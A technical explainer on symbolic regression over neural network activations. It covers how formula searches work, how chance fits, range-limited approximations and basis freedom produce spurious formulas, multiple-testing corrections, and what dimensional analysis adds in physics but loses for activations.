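# Guarding against spurious formulas when searching for equations in neural network activations

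## What a formula search over activations does and how its result can be wrong

A neural network takes in numbers that represent a text, an image or a measurement, and layers of small units combine them into new numbers to produce an answer. The activation of a unit or layer is the number, or vector of numbers, it produces on a given input. Training adjusts the constants in this arithmetic automatically, so no engineer decides what a particular unit should compute. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the units compute after training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

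Symbolic regression is one way to get a hypothesis. A computer searches for both the form of an equation and its constants, whereas in ordinary regression a researcher chooses the form, such as a straight line, and the computer finds only the constants. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, presents it as the automated version of what Kepler did by hand when he found in Tycho Brahe's tables that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbital radius. Researchers hope to do something similar with neural networks, replacing thousands of weights with one line of algebra.

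The search always returns a formula, which may be spurious. A spurious formula fits the recorded activations but does not describe what the network computes, and you cannot tell it from a good one just by looking at it.

### From recorded activations to a list of formulas

The researcher first picks a component, runs the network on a sample of inputs, and records the component's inputs and outputs. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) automates the recording with forward hooks, small pieces of code that copy values out while the network runs. It then passes the recorded data to PySR, Cranmer's open-source search program, which runs a separate search for each output. Earlier, in *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022) recorded every layer of a small network and evolved one formula per layer, with a separate weight and offset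 for each unit.

A program can alter a formula most easily when the formula is represented as a tree. In the tree for 0.8 × sin(x₁) + x₂, the plus sign is at the top, with two branches below it. One branch is x₂. The other leads to a multiplication sign, which has 0.8 on one side and sin on the other, with x₁ below the sin. The formula's complexity is its number of nodes, which here is six (plus, times, 0.8, sin, x₁ and x₂). Cranmer uses the same count by default (3.2 + x₁ has size 3) but lets the user change it. Tan and colleagues count a sine or an exponential as three, which would give the first formula a complexity of eight.

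The search changes trees in two ways. Mutation alters one spot in a tree. For example, changing the plus in 0.8 × sin(x₁) + x₂ to a times gives 0.8 × sin(x₁) × x₂. Crossover swaps branches between two formulas. Swapping the branch sin(x₁) in the original formula for a branch 1/x₃ from another formula gives 0.8/x₃ + x₂.

PySR starts from random formulas of three nodes. It draws a dozen from the current population, usually picks the fittest, changes a copy of it and replaces the oldest formula with that copy. About one change in a hundred is a crossover and the rest are mutations. After a long batch of these changes, it simplifies the algebra and fits the constants with BFGS, a standard optimiser that follows the slope of the error downhill. Fitting the constants matters because a formula with the right form but the wrong constant can have a very large error, and the search would otherwise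 discard it.

With the default settings that Cranmer lists, one round makes 300,000 changes in each of 40 populations, or 12 million trials, though many of them repeat each other. The search returns a short list containing the most accurate formula it found at each complexity. Removing every formula that a simpler one matches or beats in accuracy leaves the accuracy-complexity front. A person or a scoring rule then has to choose one formula from this front.

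Accuracy here usually means R², the share of the variation in the activation that the formula accounts for. If aᵢ is the activation on input i, ā the average activation and f(xᵢ) the formula's prediction, then

R² = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²

A perfect formula has an R² of 1, and a formula that does no better than always guessing the average has an R² of 0. R² has no lower limit. Tan and colleagues report a weighted R² of about −74 for a linear approximation to a network that predicts house prices, tested on new points around one chosen input.

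Held-out data are records that the search never saw. R² on the data used for fitting partly reflects how extensive the search was, a problem that R² on held-out data avoids. But a researcher who uses the held-out records to choose a formula, for example by scoring every formula on the front and keeping the best, has made those records part of the search.

### Four ways to be wrong

A chance fit arises when a search tries so many candidates on a finite sample that one matches by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from a related method. It passes 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a language network, with all its weights randomised, and then looks for directions in the activations that correlate with whether the review is favourable. Several pass the usual test of significance (p < 0.05). This is expected, because that threshold lets through about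 one unrelated quantity in twenty and the analysis checks many directions in many layers. The paper deliberately omits the standard correction for multiple tests and notes that the correlations would probably not survive it. A formula search has the same problem, but tests far more candidates.

A range-limited approximation matches the true function over the sampled inputs but differs from it elsewhere. Suppose a neuron computes sin(x), and x stays between −0.3 and 0.3 in the sample. The formula "x" then has an R² of about 0.9999 and a single node, so any rule that rewards simplicity will select it. At x = 3, however, the formula gives 3 and the neuron gives 0.14. Held-out data won't reveal the error if it comes from the same narrow range, as it will if the researcher set aside a random fifth of the records. Published searches do use narrow ranges. For example, Luo and colleagues trained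 one of their test networks on sin(x) + sin(x + x²) with 200 points between −1 and 1.

It is not always obvious which of these two faults is present. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on planetary orbits, fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, and ran PySR on five samples of its predictions, each with 1,000 points representing a different galaxy. The equations differed from sample to sample, and none was Newton's law. The search may have fitted accidents of each sample, or the network may really follow a different rule of thumb in each region, which is how Tan and colleagues read the result. The disagreement between samples is good evidence that no single formula here is the law, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

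A formula can also state a true relation in arbitrary coordinates. A network need not store x and y themselves. If it stores x + y and x − y, and later layers undo the mixing, its outputs are the same, but the product xy becomes a quarter of the difference of the two stored values' squares. Tan and colleagues took the three variables of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations known for chaotic behaviour, mixed them into ten channels, and trained a network on the result. The network recovered the shape of the motion only up to an arbitrary linear transformation, so the equations they extracted do not look like the textbook ones. It would be harsh to call such a formula spurious, but it is a mistake to read meaning into its particular terms and constants.

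The last fault is that a formula can capture a true correlation with a quantity the network does not use. In computer code, indentation gets deeper as brackets open, so a formula in indentation depth may fit a neuron that responds only to brackets. The correlation will hold on any amount of ordinary code. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a concept off the activations, have the same problem. Sharkey and colleagues warn that they detect correlations rather than causal variables. A probe on the layers of the randomised BERT predicts whether a review is favourable with better than trivial accuracy, even under cross-validation, although a network with random weights has never learned to use that information.

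A spurious formula is less likely when its inputs are the numbers that feed the component, as when a hook records them, because the output depends only on those inputs. But if two inputs rise and fall together and the component ignores one of them, the search may still put the ignored one in the formula. Even a correct formula for a neuron may describe a value that no later layer uses.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts failures across the whole field into four kinds, which partly overlap with the ones above. Chance fits are what it calls estimation error. Range-limited formulas and arbitrary coordinates are both cases of non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit the same data equally well. The unused correlation is a mismatch between what was measured and what is claimed. The fourth kind is misspecification, where even the best available explanation fits badly.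 This is less of a worry in a formula search because it shows up as a low R².

### Why activations are unlike laboratory data

Symbolic regression was developed for measured data, which contains noise. Cranmer lists noise among the basic difficulties of finding equations in science, and PySR has tools for handling it, including an optional step that smooths the data before the search. A trained network, by contrast, produces the same activation whenever it receives the same input, apart from rounding differences, as long as any random elements used in training are turned off.

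Statisticians met this situation in the 1980s with simulation programs. In many computer experiments, rerunning the code on the same inputs gives identical output, which *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) treats as a defining feature. A companion paper, *Designs for Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Schiller and Welch, 1989), writes the output as a simple model plus a departure from it. Traditional practice treats the departure as random measurement error. A computer experiment often has no measurement error, and the departure is then the simple model's systematic error, which is the same on every run with the same inputs.

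In a simulation of propane breaking down under heat, a quadratic fitted by least squares to a standard grid of nine runs had an average squared error of 16.3 at untried inputs. Modelling the leftover error as a separate smooth function, and choosing the nine runs to suit that model, reduced the average squared error to about 2. Some of that gain comes from the placement of the runs, but the leftover error clearly had structure worth modelling.

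A physicist with an R² of 0.95 can often attribute the missing 5% to the instrument, but that explanation isn't available for a formula fitted to a neuron. Either the formula has the wrong form, or the neuron depends on something outside the list of candidate inputs. A missing input can look a lot like noise, because two records may agree on every listed input and still differ in the activation. But averaging over repeated runs won't shrink the resulting error.

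The other big difference is how much data is available. Each laboratory measurement costs money, while a network will produce activations for as many inputs as it is given. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained networks on ten data points each, then drew 5,000 new points from each trained network for the formula search. Luo and colleagues made new inputs near their classifiers' decision boundaries because the original data contained too little information about how the networks behaved there.

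Collecting more data helps guard against chance fits. A straight line fitted to an unrelated quantity gets an R² of about 0.05 on 20 independent points and about 0.0005 on 2,000. Searching over millions of formulas raises both figures, but for a fixed set of candidates, chance fits still weaken as the number of independent points grows.

More data does not fix the other faults. With two million points between −0.3 and 0.3, the formula "x" still scores 0.9999. A point at 3 would expose the error, so the samples need to cover a wider range. More data cannot settle the choice of coordinates either, because a network that stores x + y and x − y gives the same outputs as one that stores x and y. Nor does more ordinary code help with the neuron that responds to brackets, since brackets and indentation keep appearing together. Someone has to test inputs that contain one without the other, or change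 a value inside the network and observe the effect.

### A running example

One small case will serve for the calculations from here on. The target is the activation of a single neuron in a language network, recorded at one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The search may build formulas from nine symbols:

- three candidate inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which are quantities recorded at the same token that the researcher suspects the neuron depends on
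- one constant, c, which the optimiser fits afresh for each formula
- the operators +, ×, 1/x, sin and exp

The search uses SymTorch's default operators but counts every symbol, including sin and exp, as one node. A formula can have at most nine nodes, which is a tight limit. The operators don't include subtraction or division, so x₁ − x₂ has to be written as x₁ + c × x₂ with c = −1, which takes five nodes, and x₁/x₂ as x₁ × (1/x₂), which takes four. The formula sin(c × x₁) + x₂ × x₃ takes eight.

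The data are 2,000 tokens, 50 from each of 40 documents. Each token gives one row of four numbers: the three inputs and the activation. Rows from the same document tend to resemble each other because they share a subject and an author, so there may be fewer than 2,000 independent observations.

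## Counting the candidate formulas before the search

The best fit that arises by chance improves as the number of candidate formulas grows. The allowed symbols and the size limit determine that number, so a researcher can calculate it before the search starts.

The count builds up one node at a time. Let T(k) be the number of trees with exactly k nodes. In the running example a one-node tree is x₁, x₂, x₃ or c, so T(1) = 4. Every larger tree has an operator at the top. If that operator is 1/x, sin or exp, a single branch of k − 1 nodes hangs below it, which gives 3T(k − 1) trees. If it is + or ×, two branches share the k − 1 nodes, and every way of sharing them counts:

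T(k) = 3T(k − 1) + 2 Σ T(i) × T(k − 1 − i), where i runs from 1 to k − 2

For three nodes this comes to 3 × 12 + 2 × 4 × 4 = 68.

| Nodes | Trees of that size | Trees up to that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 68 | 84 |
| 5 | 2,564 | 3,044 |
| 7 | 121,156 | 141,492 |
| 9 | 6,392,324 | 7,404,740 |

So there are about 7.4 million candidate formulas, most of them at the size limit. Raising the limit by one node multiplies the total by seven or eight, and a limit of 20 nodes would give about 5 × 10¹⁶ candidates.

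Many of these trees are the same formula. Of the 32 three-node trees with + or × at the top, 12 are mirror images of others, such as x₂ + x₁ and x₁ + x₂. Constants create more duplicates, because c + c is just another constant once the optimiser has fitted it. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) counted formulas in one variable with up to ten nodes. A naive count of symbol lists gave about 168 million, of which 5.2 million were valid trees and only 134,234 were distinct formulas. *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, Olivetti de Franca and colleagues, 2024) used a similar set of operators and a more efficient way of spotting duplicates. It found about 50 trees for every distinct formula at that size, and the ratio grew with length. A fifty-fold cut would leave about 150,000 formulas in the running example, but the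 ratio there is probably lower because having three inputs gives constants fewer chances to merge.

### The fit that chance alone produces

Suppose none of the candidates is related to the activation. A candidate's values on the n rows, with their mean subtracted, give a direction in n-dimensional space, and so do the activation's. Their correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) studies chance correlation as the smallest angle among random points on a sphere. With enough random directions, one will point fairly close to the activation's, so that candidate will correlate with the activation by chance.

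To turn this into a number, start with one useless candidate and give it the best slope and offset, so that its R² is the squared correlation. If the values are independent and normally distributed, this R² follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2, a classical result that *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) takes as its starting point. The probability of an R² above r then shrinks roughly as (1 − r)^((n−2)/2). Hero and Rajaratnam (2011), in *Large Scale Correlation Screening*, give this form for strong correlations, with a factor in front that matters much less than the power. Leaving that factor out, M independent candidates should produce about

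M × (1 − r)^((n−2)/2)

fits better than r. The best of them should lie near the r at which this expected number is 1. Solving for r, and ignoring the difference between n − 2 and n, gives

best chance R² ≈ 1 − M^(−2/n)

When the expected R² of the best useless formula is small, it is close to 2 ln(M)/n. In the running example, ln(M) is 15.8 and n is 2,000, so this R² should be about 0.016.

Other results agree with the formula. In *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, Cai and Jiang (2011) studied the largest correlation between any two of p unrelated variables. When ln(p) grows as βn, this correlation approaches √(1 − e^(−4β)), which matches the formula if M is the number of pairs, about p²/2. *Foundational principles for large scale inference* (2015) reports that reliably screening ten billion variables for correlations above 0.6 requires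 at least 200 samples. For all pairs of ten billion variables and n = 200, the formula gives a chance correlation of 0.60.

An R² of 0.016 is so far below 0.9 that chance is not a serious explanation for the whole fit of a formula with an R² of 0.9 on 2,000 independent rows. Chance may still explain the last term, though. A useless term can remove up to about 1.6% of the remaining error, so if a longer formula raises R² from 0.900 to 0.9015, the improvement is no larger than chance could produce.

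The number of rows affects the chance R² far more than the number of candidates, M, because the chance R² depends on M only through its logarithm. Cutting M to 150,000 lowers the chance R² from 0.016 to 0.012. With the original M, it rises to 0.15 if the 2,000 tokens have an effective sample size of 200, meaning they carry only as much information as 200 independent tokens.

### Fitted constants and spikes

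The formula assumes that every candidate has a slope and an offset that use no nodes. In the running example they add four nodes, since f has to become c × f + c. A candidate without them must match the size of the activation as well as its shape, so the estimate is too high for many of the 7.4 million trees.

Constants inside a formula increase the number of candidates. The tree sin(c × x₁) counts as one candidate, but each value of c gives a different curve. If x₁ is spread evenly between −5 and 5, values of c spaced 0.63 apart give nearly uncorrelated curves, so letting c run up to 1,000 gives about 1,600 candidates instead of one. BFGS stops at the first low point in the error, so it will not try them all. Repeated restarts let it try more of them, and Kronberger's group allowed up to 340 restarts per formula in their exhaustive search.

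The worst case combines a flexible constant with an uneven activation. Suppose a neuron is close to zero on 1,999 tokens and very large on one, which accounts for 90% of the variation. The six-node formula c × 1/(x₁ + c), with separate constants, can put a narrow spike at that token if no other token has the same x₁, so it can reach an R² of about 0.9 whatever the neuron computes. The optimiser is unlikely to find so narrow a spike, but the estimate of 0.016 offers no protection if it does. The estimate assumes well-behaved values, so a researcher should plot the activation before relying on it.

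### Candidates that resemble each other

The derivation also treats the candidates as independent, although some, such as x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + sin(x₂), may rise and fall almost together. Similar candidates succeed or fail together, so M of them behave like a smaller number of independent ones. If the 7.4 million behaved like 10,000, the chance R² would be 0.009. Using the full count is therefore cautious, and the overestimate is limited because the chance R² depends on the logarithm of M.

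*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) derives the distribution of the maximum spurious correlation, which is the highest correlation that any combination of s variables, chosen from p, can reach with a response that is independent of all of them. For s = 1 and independent variables, n times the squared maximum is close to 2 ln(p) − ln(ln(p)) plus a random term that does not grow with p, where n is the sample size. In the running example, this means the highest R² reached by chance has a median of 0.014 and exceeds 0.017 about one time in twenty. The simple formula's R² of 0.016 falls between these two values. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 variables, making 500 of them strongly correlated (0.8) with each other changed the distribution only modestly.

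The maximum rises quickly as s grows, because each added variable is the best of a large pool. One of their examples uses gene activity in 90 people. A standard selection method chose 25 of 47,292 measurements to predict the activity of one gene, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones, but the best 23 measurements would typically reach 0.99 by chance. Of the selections they list, only those with two or three measurements had correlations above the level that chance exceeds one time in ten, and the selection of three was only slightly above it (0.701 against 0.690).

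Fan and colleagues find these levels when the variables depend on each other by multiplying the centred rows by random normal weights and recomputing the best fit many times. *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (Fan and Zhou, 2015) extends the method to yes-or-no outcomes. Among 246 children with neuroblastoma, a model with 17 of 10,707 genes predicted three-year event-free survival significantly better than the best chance fit, but a model with 40 genes did not.

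This standard is severe because it compares the selected variables with the best possible selection, which the selection method may not have found. In simulations where four variables mattered, the test classified the result as spurious in 40 to 70% of runs with 100 rows, and in 3 to 20% with 160. So a correct formula can fail the test when there are too few data to distinguish it from chance.

### Correcting for many tests

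A formula's p-value is the probability that a useless candidate would fit at least as well as it does. With 2,000 independent rows, any formula with an R² above 0.0019 has a p-value below 0.05. If all 7.4 million candidates were useless, about 370,000 of them would still pass that test.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of accepting even one useless candidate. The Bonferroni correction keeps it below 5% by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, and it works even when the tests depend on each other. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/7,404,740, or about 7 × 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.017. A formula with an R² of 0.01 has a p-value of about 7 in a million, which would look convincing if the researcher had named the formula in advance. But among 7.4 million useless candidates, more than fifty should score at least that high by chance.

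The false discovery rate is the expected share of spurious results among those accepted. Controlling it suits a researcher who wants formulas for many neurons and can tolerate a few mistakes. If q is the share the researcher will tolerate, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position j where the p-value is at most jq/m, and accepts the first j results. With 600 neurons and q = 0.1, the threshold for the 60th smallest p-value is 0.01. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies this procedure to comparisons between models' representations. In a formula search, each neuron's p-value must already account for the millions of formulas tried on that neuron.

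Both corrections assume a fixed list of tests. A genetic search has no such list, because the next formula it tries depends on how earlier formulas fitted the same data. The method in *The permuted score test for robust differential expression analysis* (2025) can stop testing a hypothesis once there is enough evidence to decide it or further testing looks futile, but even this method begins with m stated hypotheses.

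The number of formulas evaluated is a poor substitute for m. PySR's 12 million trials per round exceed the number of trees in the running example. In the runs that Kronberger and colleagues logged, only 10 to 20% of the formulas evaluated were distinct after simplification. On one data set, with a limit of 10 or 12 nodes, about half were equivalent to a constant. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (Olivetti de Franca and Kronberger, 2025) describes a search that avoids much of this repetition by storing equivalent formulas together, so that it can recognise one it has already fitted. But counting only the distinct formulas visited is too lenient, because the data guided the search and a different sample would have led it to other formulas.

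A safer choice for m is the number of formulas that the search could have reached. The winner cannot fit better than the best formula in that set, so a threshold for 7.4 million candidates holds whichever of them the search tries, apart from the extra flexibility of fitted constants. The threshold may be stricter than necessary, because a search can miss the best formula. In 50 runs on each of two data sets, Kronberger's genetic search never found the best formula of up to 10 or 12 nodes. A weighted correction, which is roughly what description length provides, is less strict for short formulas. Repeating the whole search on shuffled data directly measures how well the search can fit by chance.

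### Choices outside the search

So far, M counts the candidates in one search on one neuron. Suppose the researcher searches 50 neurons in each of 12 layers and tries four versions of each target: the activation itself, its square, its absolute value and its rank among the 2,000 rows. That makes 12 × 50 × 4 = 2,400 searches and about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ candidates.

| Independent rows | One search (7.4 million) | All 2,400 searches (18 billion) |
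|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The last row shows the extreme case, where each of the 40 documents counts as a single observation. With 2,000 independent rows, running many searches barely changes the chance R², but it can produce many more false results. If the researcher corrects each search separately at the 5% level, up to 120 of the 2,400 searches will on average return a useless formula that passes. To keep the error at 5% across all the searches, the researcher must divide the significance threshold by a further 2,400, which raises the required R² from 0.017 to 0.024.

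Adding a logarithm to the operators raises the count for one search from 7.4 million to 20.4 million formulas, including all of the original 7.4 million. A new random seed adds nothing if M already covers every reachable formula. Choosing a subset of tokens can raise the chance R² much more, because it reduces n. If a researcher looks only at nouns and has 200 of them, the chance R² is at least 0.15 before counting the other subsets they might have chosen.

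*Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) treats this kind of choice as part of the search. It searches thousands of combinations of representation, region, time window, operator and threshold for early signs of later behaviour, and calibrates the whole procedure at once.

The choice of analysis can matter even if the researcher runs only one search. Someone who plots the activations, notices a curve and decides to square the target has used the data to choose an analysis, and might have chosen a different one on another sample. Readers can't count the alternatives unless the researcher lists them.

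### What to write down first

A researcher can still try any number of formulas on one set of documents, then choose one, fix its constants, and test it on held-out documents. M is then 1, and with 2,000 independent tokens the chance R² drops back to 0.0005, the value for a single straight-line fit. New activations are easy to collect, so researchers rarely have a good reason to skip this test.

Before the main search, the researcher should write down:

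- which neuron and layer they will search, how they chose them, and how many others they looked at
- which documents and tokens they will use, what they will leave out, and a low estimate of the number of independent rows
- the candidate inputs and any transformation of the target
- the operators, the size limit and the resulting M, multiplied by the number of searches
- the number of seeds and rounds, and when the search will stop
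- the rule for choosing one formula from the accuracy-complexity front
- the R² that the formula has to beat, and the documents set aside for the final test

If researchers change something later, they should record the change and the reason, add the new candidates to M and recalculate the threshold. If they make the change after looking at the final test documents, they also need to collect new test documents.

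## Choosing coordinates when activations have no units

In physics, units rule out most candidate formulas before any fitting begins. A search on physical data can skip every formula that contains a meaningless step, such as adding a length to a time or taking the sine of a mass. Activations have no units, so a search over them cannot use this filter.

Quantities can be added or subtracted only if they have the same units. Multiplying two quantities multiplies their units. Functions such as sin, exp and log accept and return only pure numbers, and the finished formula must have the units of the target. In *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints*, Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis (2023) search for a velocity formula of at most five symbols, chosen from +, /, cos, v₀ (a velocity), x (a length) and t (a time). Only six of the 268 candidates have the right units. One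 of these is v₀ + x/t, while v₀ + x is ruled out because it adds a length to a velocity.

### The gravity example

Units can also reduce the number of variables. If a relation involves n quantities whose units combine k independent base units, the Buckingham π theorem lets a researcher rewrite it in terms of n − k pure numbers, each a product of powers of the original quantities.

Take the gravitational force F between masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. With the gravitational constant G, that makes five quantities. Their units combine mass, length and time, so two pure numbers are enough. To find the first, look for powers a, b and c that give Gᵃ × m₁ᵇ × rᶜ the units of a force:

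- time: a force has time⁻² and so does G, so a = 1
- mass: a force has mass¹ and G has mass⁻¹, so b = 2
- length: a force has length¹ and G has length³, so c = −2

So G·m₁²/r² is a force, and dividing F by it leaves a pure number. The other pure number is m₁/m₂. The first has to be a function of the second, which gives

F = (G·m₁²/r²) · f(m₁/m₂)

Only one unknown function of one variable remains. In Newton's law it is f(u) = 1/u.

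This makes the search much smaller. With the operators of the running example, Newton's law takes ten nodes when written in full. G, m₁, m₂, r and c can form about 126 million trees of up to ten nodes. The reduced law, 1/u, takes two nodes, and u and c can form only eight trees of up to two nodes.

The theorem does not determine which pure numbers to use. If the researcher divides F by G·m₁·m₂/r² instead, f is the constant 1, which leaves nothing to search for. *Enhancing Symbolic Regression and Universal Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Dimensional Analysis* (Podina, Darooneh and colleagues, 2024) points out the same freedom in the similar problem of gravitational potential energy, where six quantities reduce to three pure numbers.

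### What units add to a search

*AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) describes a search program that automates this calculation. The program stores each variable's units as a list of powers, solves the resulting linear equations, and favors solutions in which each new variable involves few of the old ones. For the gravitational force between two bodies with three position coordinates each, it reduces nine inputs to six. It recovered all 100 equations in a test set from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, and 93 without the units step, though Udrescu and Tegmark had tuned it on the same equations. Without units, the program had to train a neural network on the data and use it to look for symmetries and separable parts, which took six rounds for the gravity law. They conclude that units often save a lot of time but usually aren't necessary.

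Podina and colleagues used the Buckingham π theorem to convert their data to dimensionless numbers before running PySR. On seven equations with ten training points each, they report significantly lower error on both the training and the test points. One of the seven, Coulomb's law, reduces to a single dimensionless number that is the same for every data point, so they didn't need to run a search for it.

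PhySO, a program built by Tenachi's group, keeps the units and checks them each time it adds a symbol to an unfinished formula. The group argues that converting everything to pure numbers throws away useful information. In the gravity problem, for instance, the converted search can try m₂/m₁ − x₂/x₁, a ratio of masses minus a ratio of positions. The conversion doesn't admit any new laws, because G·m₁²/x₁² times that difference also has the units of a force. But that formula is long in the original variables and short in the converted ones, so a search that favours short formulas will reach it much sooner with the converted variables.

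On the Feynman equations, PhySO recovered the exact formula 58.5% of the time, against about 42% for Deep Symbolic Regression, a similar program that doesn't use units. The comparison is loose, because Deep Symbolic Regression could try only half as many formulas and about 5% of its score comes from other equations. A cleaner test is to run PhySO with and without units. On six equations from physics and astronomy, with five runs each, removing units lowered average recovery from 100% to 37%, and recovery of Newton's law of gravitation from 100% to 20%.

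Requiring valid units can also hinder the search. One of the six equations, a density profile for dark matter, is simple enough that a purely random search found it in all five runs. Random search restricted to valid units found it in only one run, which Tenachi and colleagues attribute to how restrictive the unit rules are.

All of this depends on knowing the units of the constants. The sum v₀ + x is invalid, but v₀ + c × x is valid if c has units of 1/s. If constants can have any units, a search can fix every mismatch by adding two nodes, a constant and a multiplication. In the gravity test above, PhySO had to fit the value of G but was given its units. When the units are unknown, Tenachi and colleagues suggest supplying one constant in the units of each variable and letting the program combine them. This worked for G and for the gas constant, though they say such problems are typically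 harder.

Even when a search doesn't use units, they make some spurious formulas easy to spot afterwards. AI Feynman returns to the original variables if its search on the converted ones fails. One formula it proposed for a kinetic energy K was K = arcsin(0.169 × exp(−3.142m + w)), where m is a mass and w a velocity. A reader can reject this formula without seeing the data because it adds a multiple of a mass to a velocity.

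### What a search over activations loses

Suppose that in the running example x₁ were a length, x₂ a time and x₃ a mass, the target were a length, and c were a pure number. Only four of the 68 three-node trees would pass a unit check: x₁ + x₁, c × x₁, x₁ × c and 1/(1/x₁), which are all multiples of x₁. If c could have any units, 13 would pass. Activations have no units, so all 68 trees pass, including sin(exp(x₂)) and x₁ + x₃, as do all 7.4 million trees in the full search.

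When physicists combine measured quantities into dimensionless ones, they end up with fewer variables. Activations are already dimensionless, so this step can't reduce the number of variables.

Symmetries of the task are a safer source of constraints than invented units. A researcher could label one input a position in the text and another a count of open brackets, and forbid adding them. Tenachi and colleagues mention that their method extends to non-physical units such as dollars or heads of population. But a network's computation may not follow these rules. Many language networks begin by adding a vector that represents a word to a vector that represents its position, so a ban on mixed sums could exclude the correct formula.

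### Basis freedom with two units

Without units, the researcher also has less reason to trust the variables themselves. A network's internal coordinates can change without changing anything it computes, a property called basis freedom.

For example, a layer might have two units, h₁ = ReLU(p) and h₂ = ReLU(q), where p and q are weighted sums of the inputs and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The next layer computes y = 3h₁ + 5h₂.

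If we swap the two units along with their weights, the first unit computes ReLU(q) and y is 5 times the first unit plus 3 times the second, so y doesn't change. The order of the units is therefore arbitrary, and "unit 1" in one trained network need not correspond to "unit 1" in another.

Doubling all the weights into h₁ and halving the weight out of it leaves y unchanged. Since ReLU(2p) = 2 × ReLU(p), h₁ doubles while its outgoing weight drops from 3 to 1.5. Any positive rescaling factor works, but a negative one doesn't, because ReLU(−p) is not −ReLU(p). The overall size of a constant in a formula for h₁ therefore carries no information by itself.

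Rotating a transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds its results to, leaves the network's output unchanged if every layer that reads or writes the stream is adjusted to match. For example, suppose the stream has two channels, a and b, and a later layer reads 3a + b. Rotating the channels by 45 degrees replaces them with (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. The later layer gets exactly the same number if its weights change from 3 and 1 to √2 and 2√2.

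Rotation does the most damage to a formula search. Suppose a = x₁ × x₂, which takes three nodes, and b = x₃, which takes one. After the rotation, the first channel is (x₁ × x₂ − x₃)/√2, which takes nine nodes with the operators of the running example, the search's limit. In a stream with 768 channels, a random rotation would mix all 768 quantities into every channel, and no short formula would fit any of them.

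Trained networks contain such mixtures. Tan and colleagues trained a network to predict how particles accelerate. One part computed a message for each pair of particles, and another turned the summed messages into an acceleration. Forces add up, so the second part must respond linearly to the messages. This means that a message with as many components as the force can be any invertible linear mixture of the force components. For particles joined by springs, one recovered message was close to (1/r − 1) × (1.86Δx + 0.89Δy), where Δx and Δy are the separations along the two axes and r is the distance. The dependence on r is right, but the coefficients 1.86 and 0.89 are specific to the mixture this network learned.

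A neuron may also distort a quantity nonlinearly. In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, Patel and Wetzel (2025) consider a neuron that computes φ(g(x)), where g is a meaningful quantity and φ is an unknown invertible function. The gradient of φ(g(x)), the direction in the input space in which it rises fastest, is the same as that of g(x), or exactly opposite if φ is decreasing. So they search for a formula whose gradient has the same direction as the neuron's, regardless of length. When applied to a network trained to tell whether two measurements came from the same moving particle, the method recovered v² + x² for a particle with energy ½v² + ½x².

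The method removes the distortion within one neuron but can't undo a mixture of several, because mixing changes the gradient's direction. It also needs at least two inputs, because with only one, the gradient's direction shows only whether the neuron's value is rising or falling.

### When some axes are special

A basis is privileged when the network or its training treats the axes individually, so that a rotation makes a difference. For example, ReLU maps the point (1, −1) to (1, 0), but if we rotate the point counterclockwise by 45 degrees, apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again. A researcher therefore has some reason to search for a formula for a single ReLU unit, but much less for a single channel of the residual stream.

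The residual stream has no such function acting on each channel, so its axes are arbitrary in theory, but in practice they aren't fully interchangeable. In many trained transformers, a few channels carry values far larger than the rest, and a random rotation would spread those values over all the channels. A plausible cause is Adam, the usual optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so its steps depend on which axes the weights are written in.

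A researcher can look for privileged axes by comparing the recorded channels with randomly rotated copies. If the originals have much more extreme values, their axes are probably privileged, though each channel may still represent more than one thing.

In one version of the particle networks, Tan and colleagues penalised the sum of the absolute values of the message components. This penalty depends on the choice of axes. For example, rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees raises its penalty from 1 to 1.41. Yet one message from this version, for an inverse-square force, combined Δx and Δy in equal parts. This is probably because the forces point in all directions about equally often, which makes the average penalty about the same for any pair of perpendicular axes. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the researcher's x and y.

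### The cost of choosing a direction

Letting the search choose the direction as well as the formula makes chance fits far more likely, although it is easy to do and seems natural if no channel is special. For each candidate formula, the search would use ordinary least squares to find the weighted sum of channels that best matches the formula's values.

Suppose that there are 768 channels and 2,000 independent tokens. After subtracting the mean, a formula's values are a direction in a space of 1,999 dimensions. The weighted sums of channels fill 768 of those dimensions. A direction unrelated to any of them will have, on average, 768/1,999 of its squared length inside that part of the space, so the expected R² is

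768/1,999 ≈ 0.38

This holds for a single formula chosen in advance and unrelated to the network. Trying all 7.4 million formulas and keeping the best raises it to about 0.46, if the candidates behave independently.
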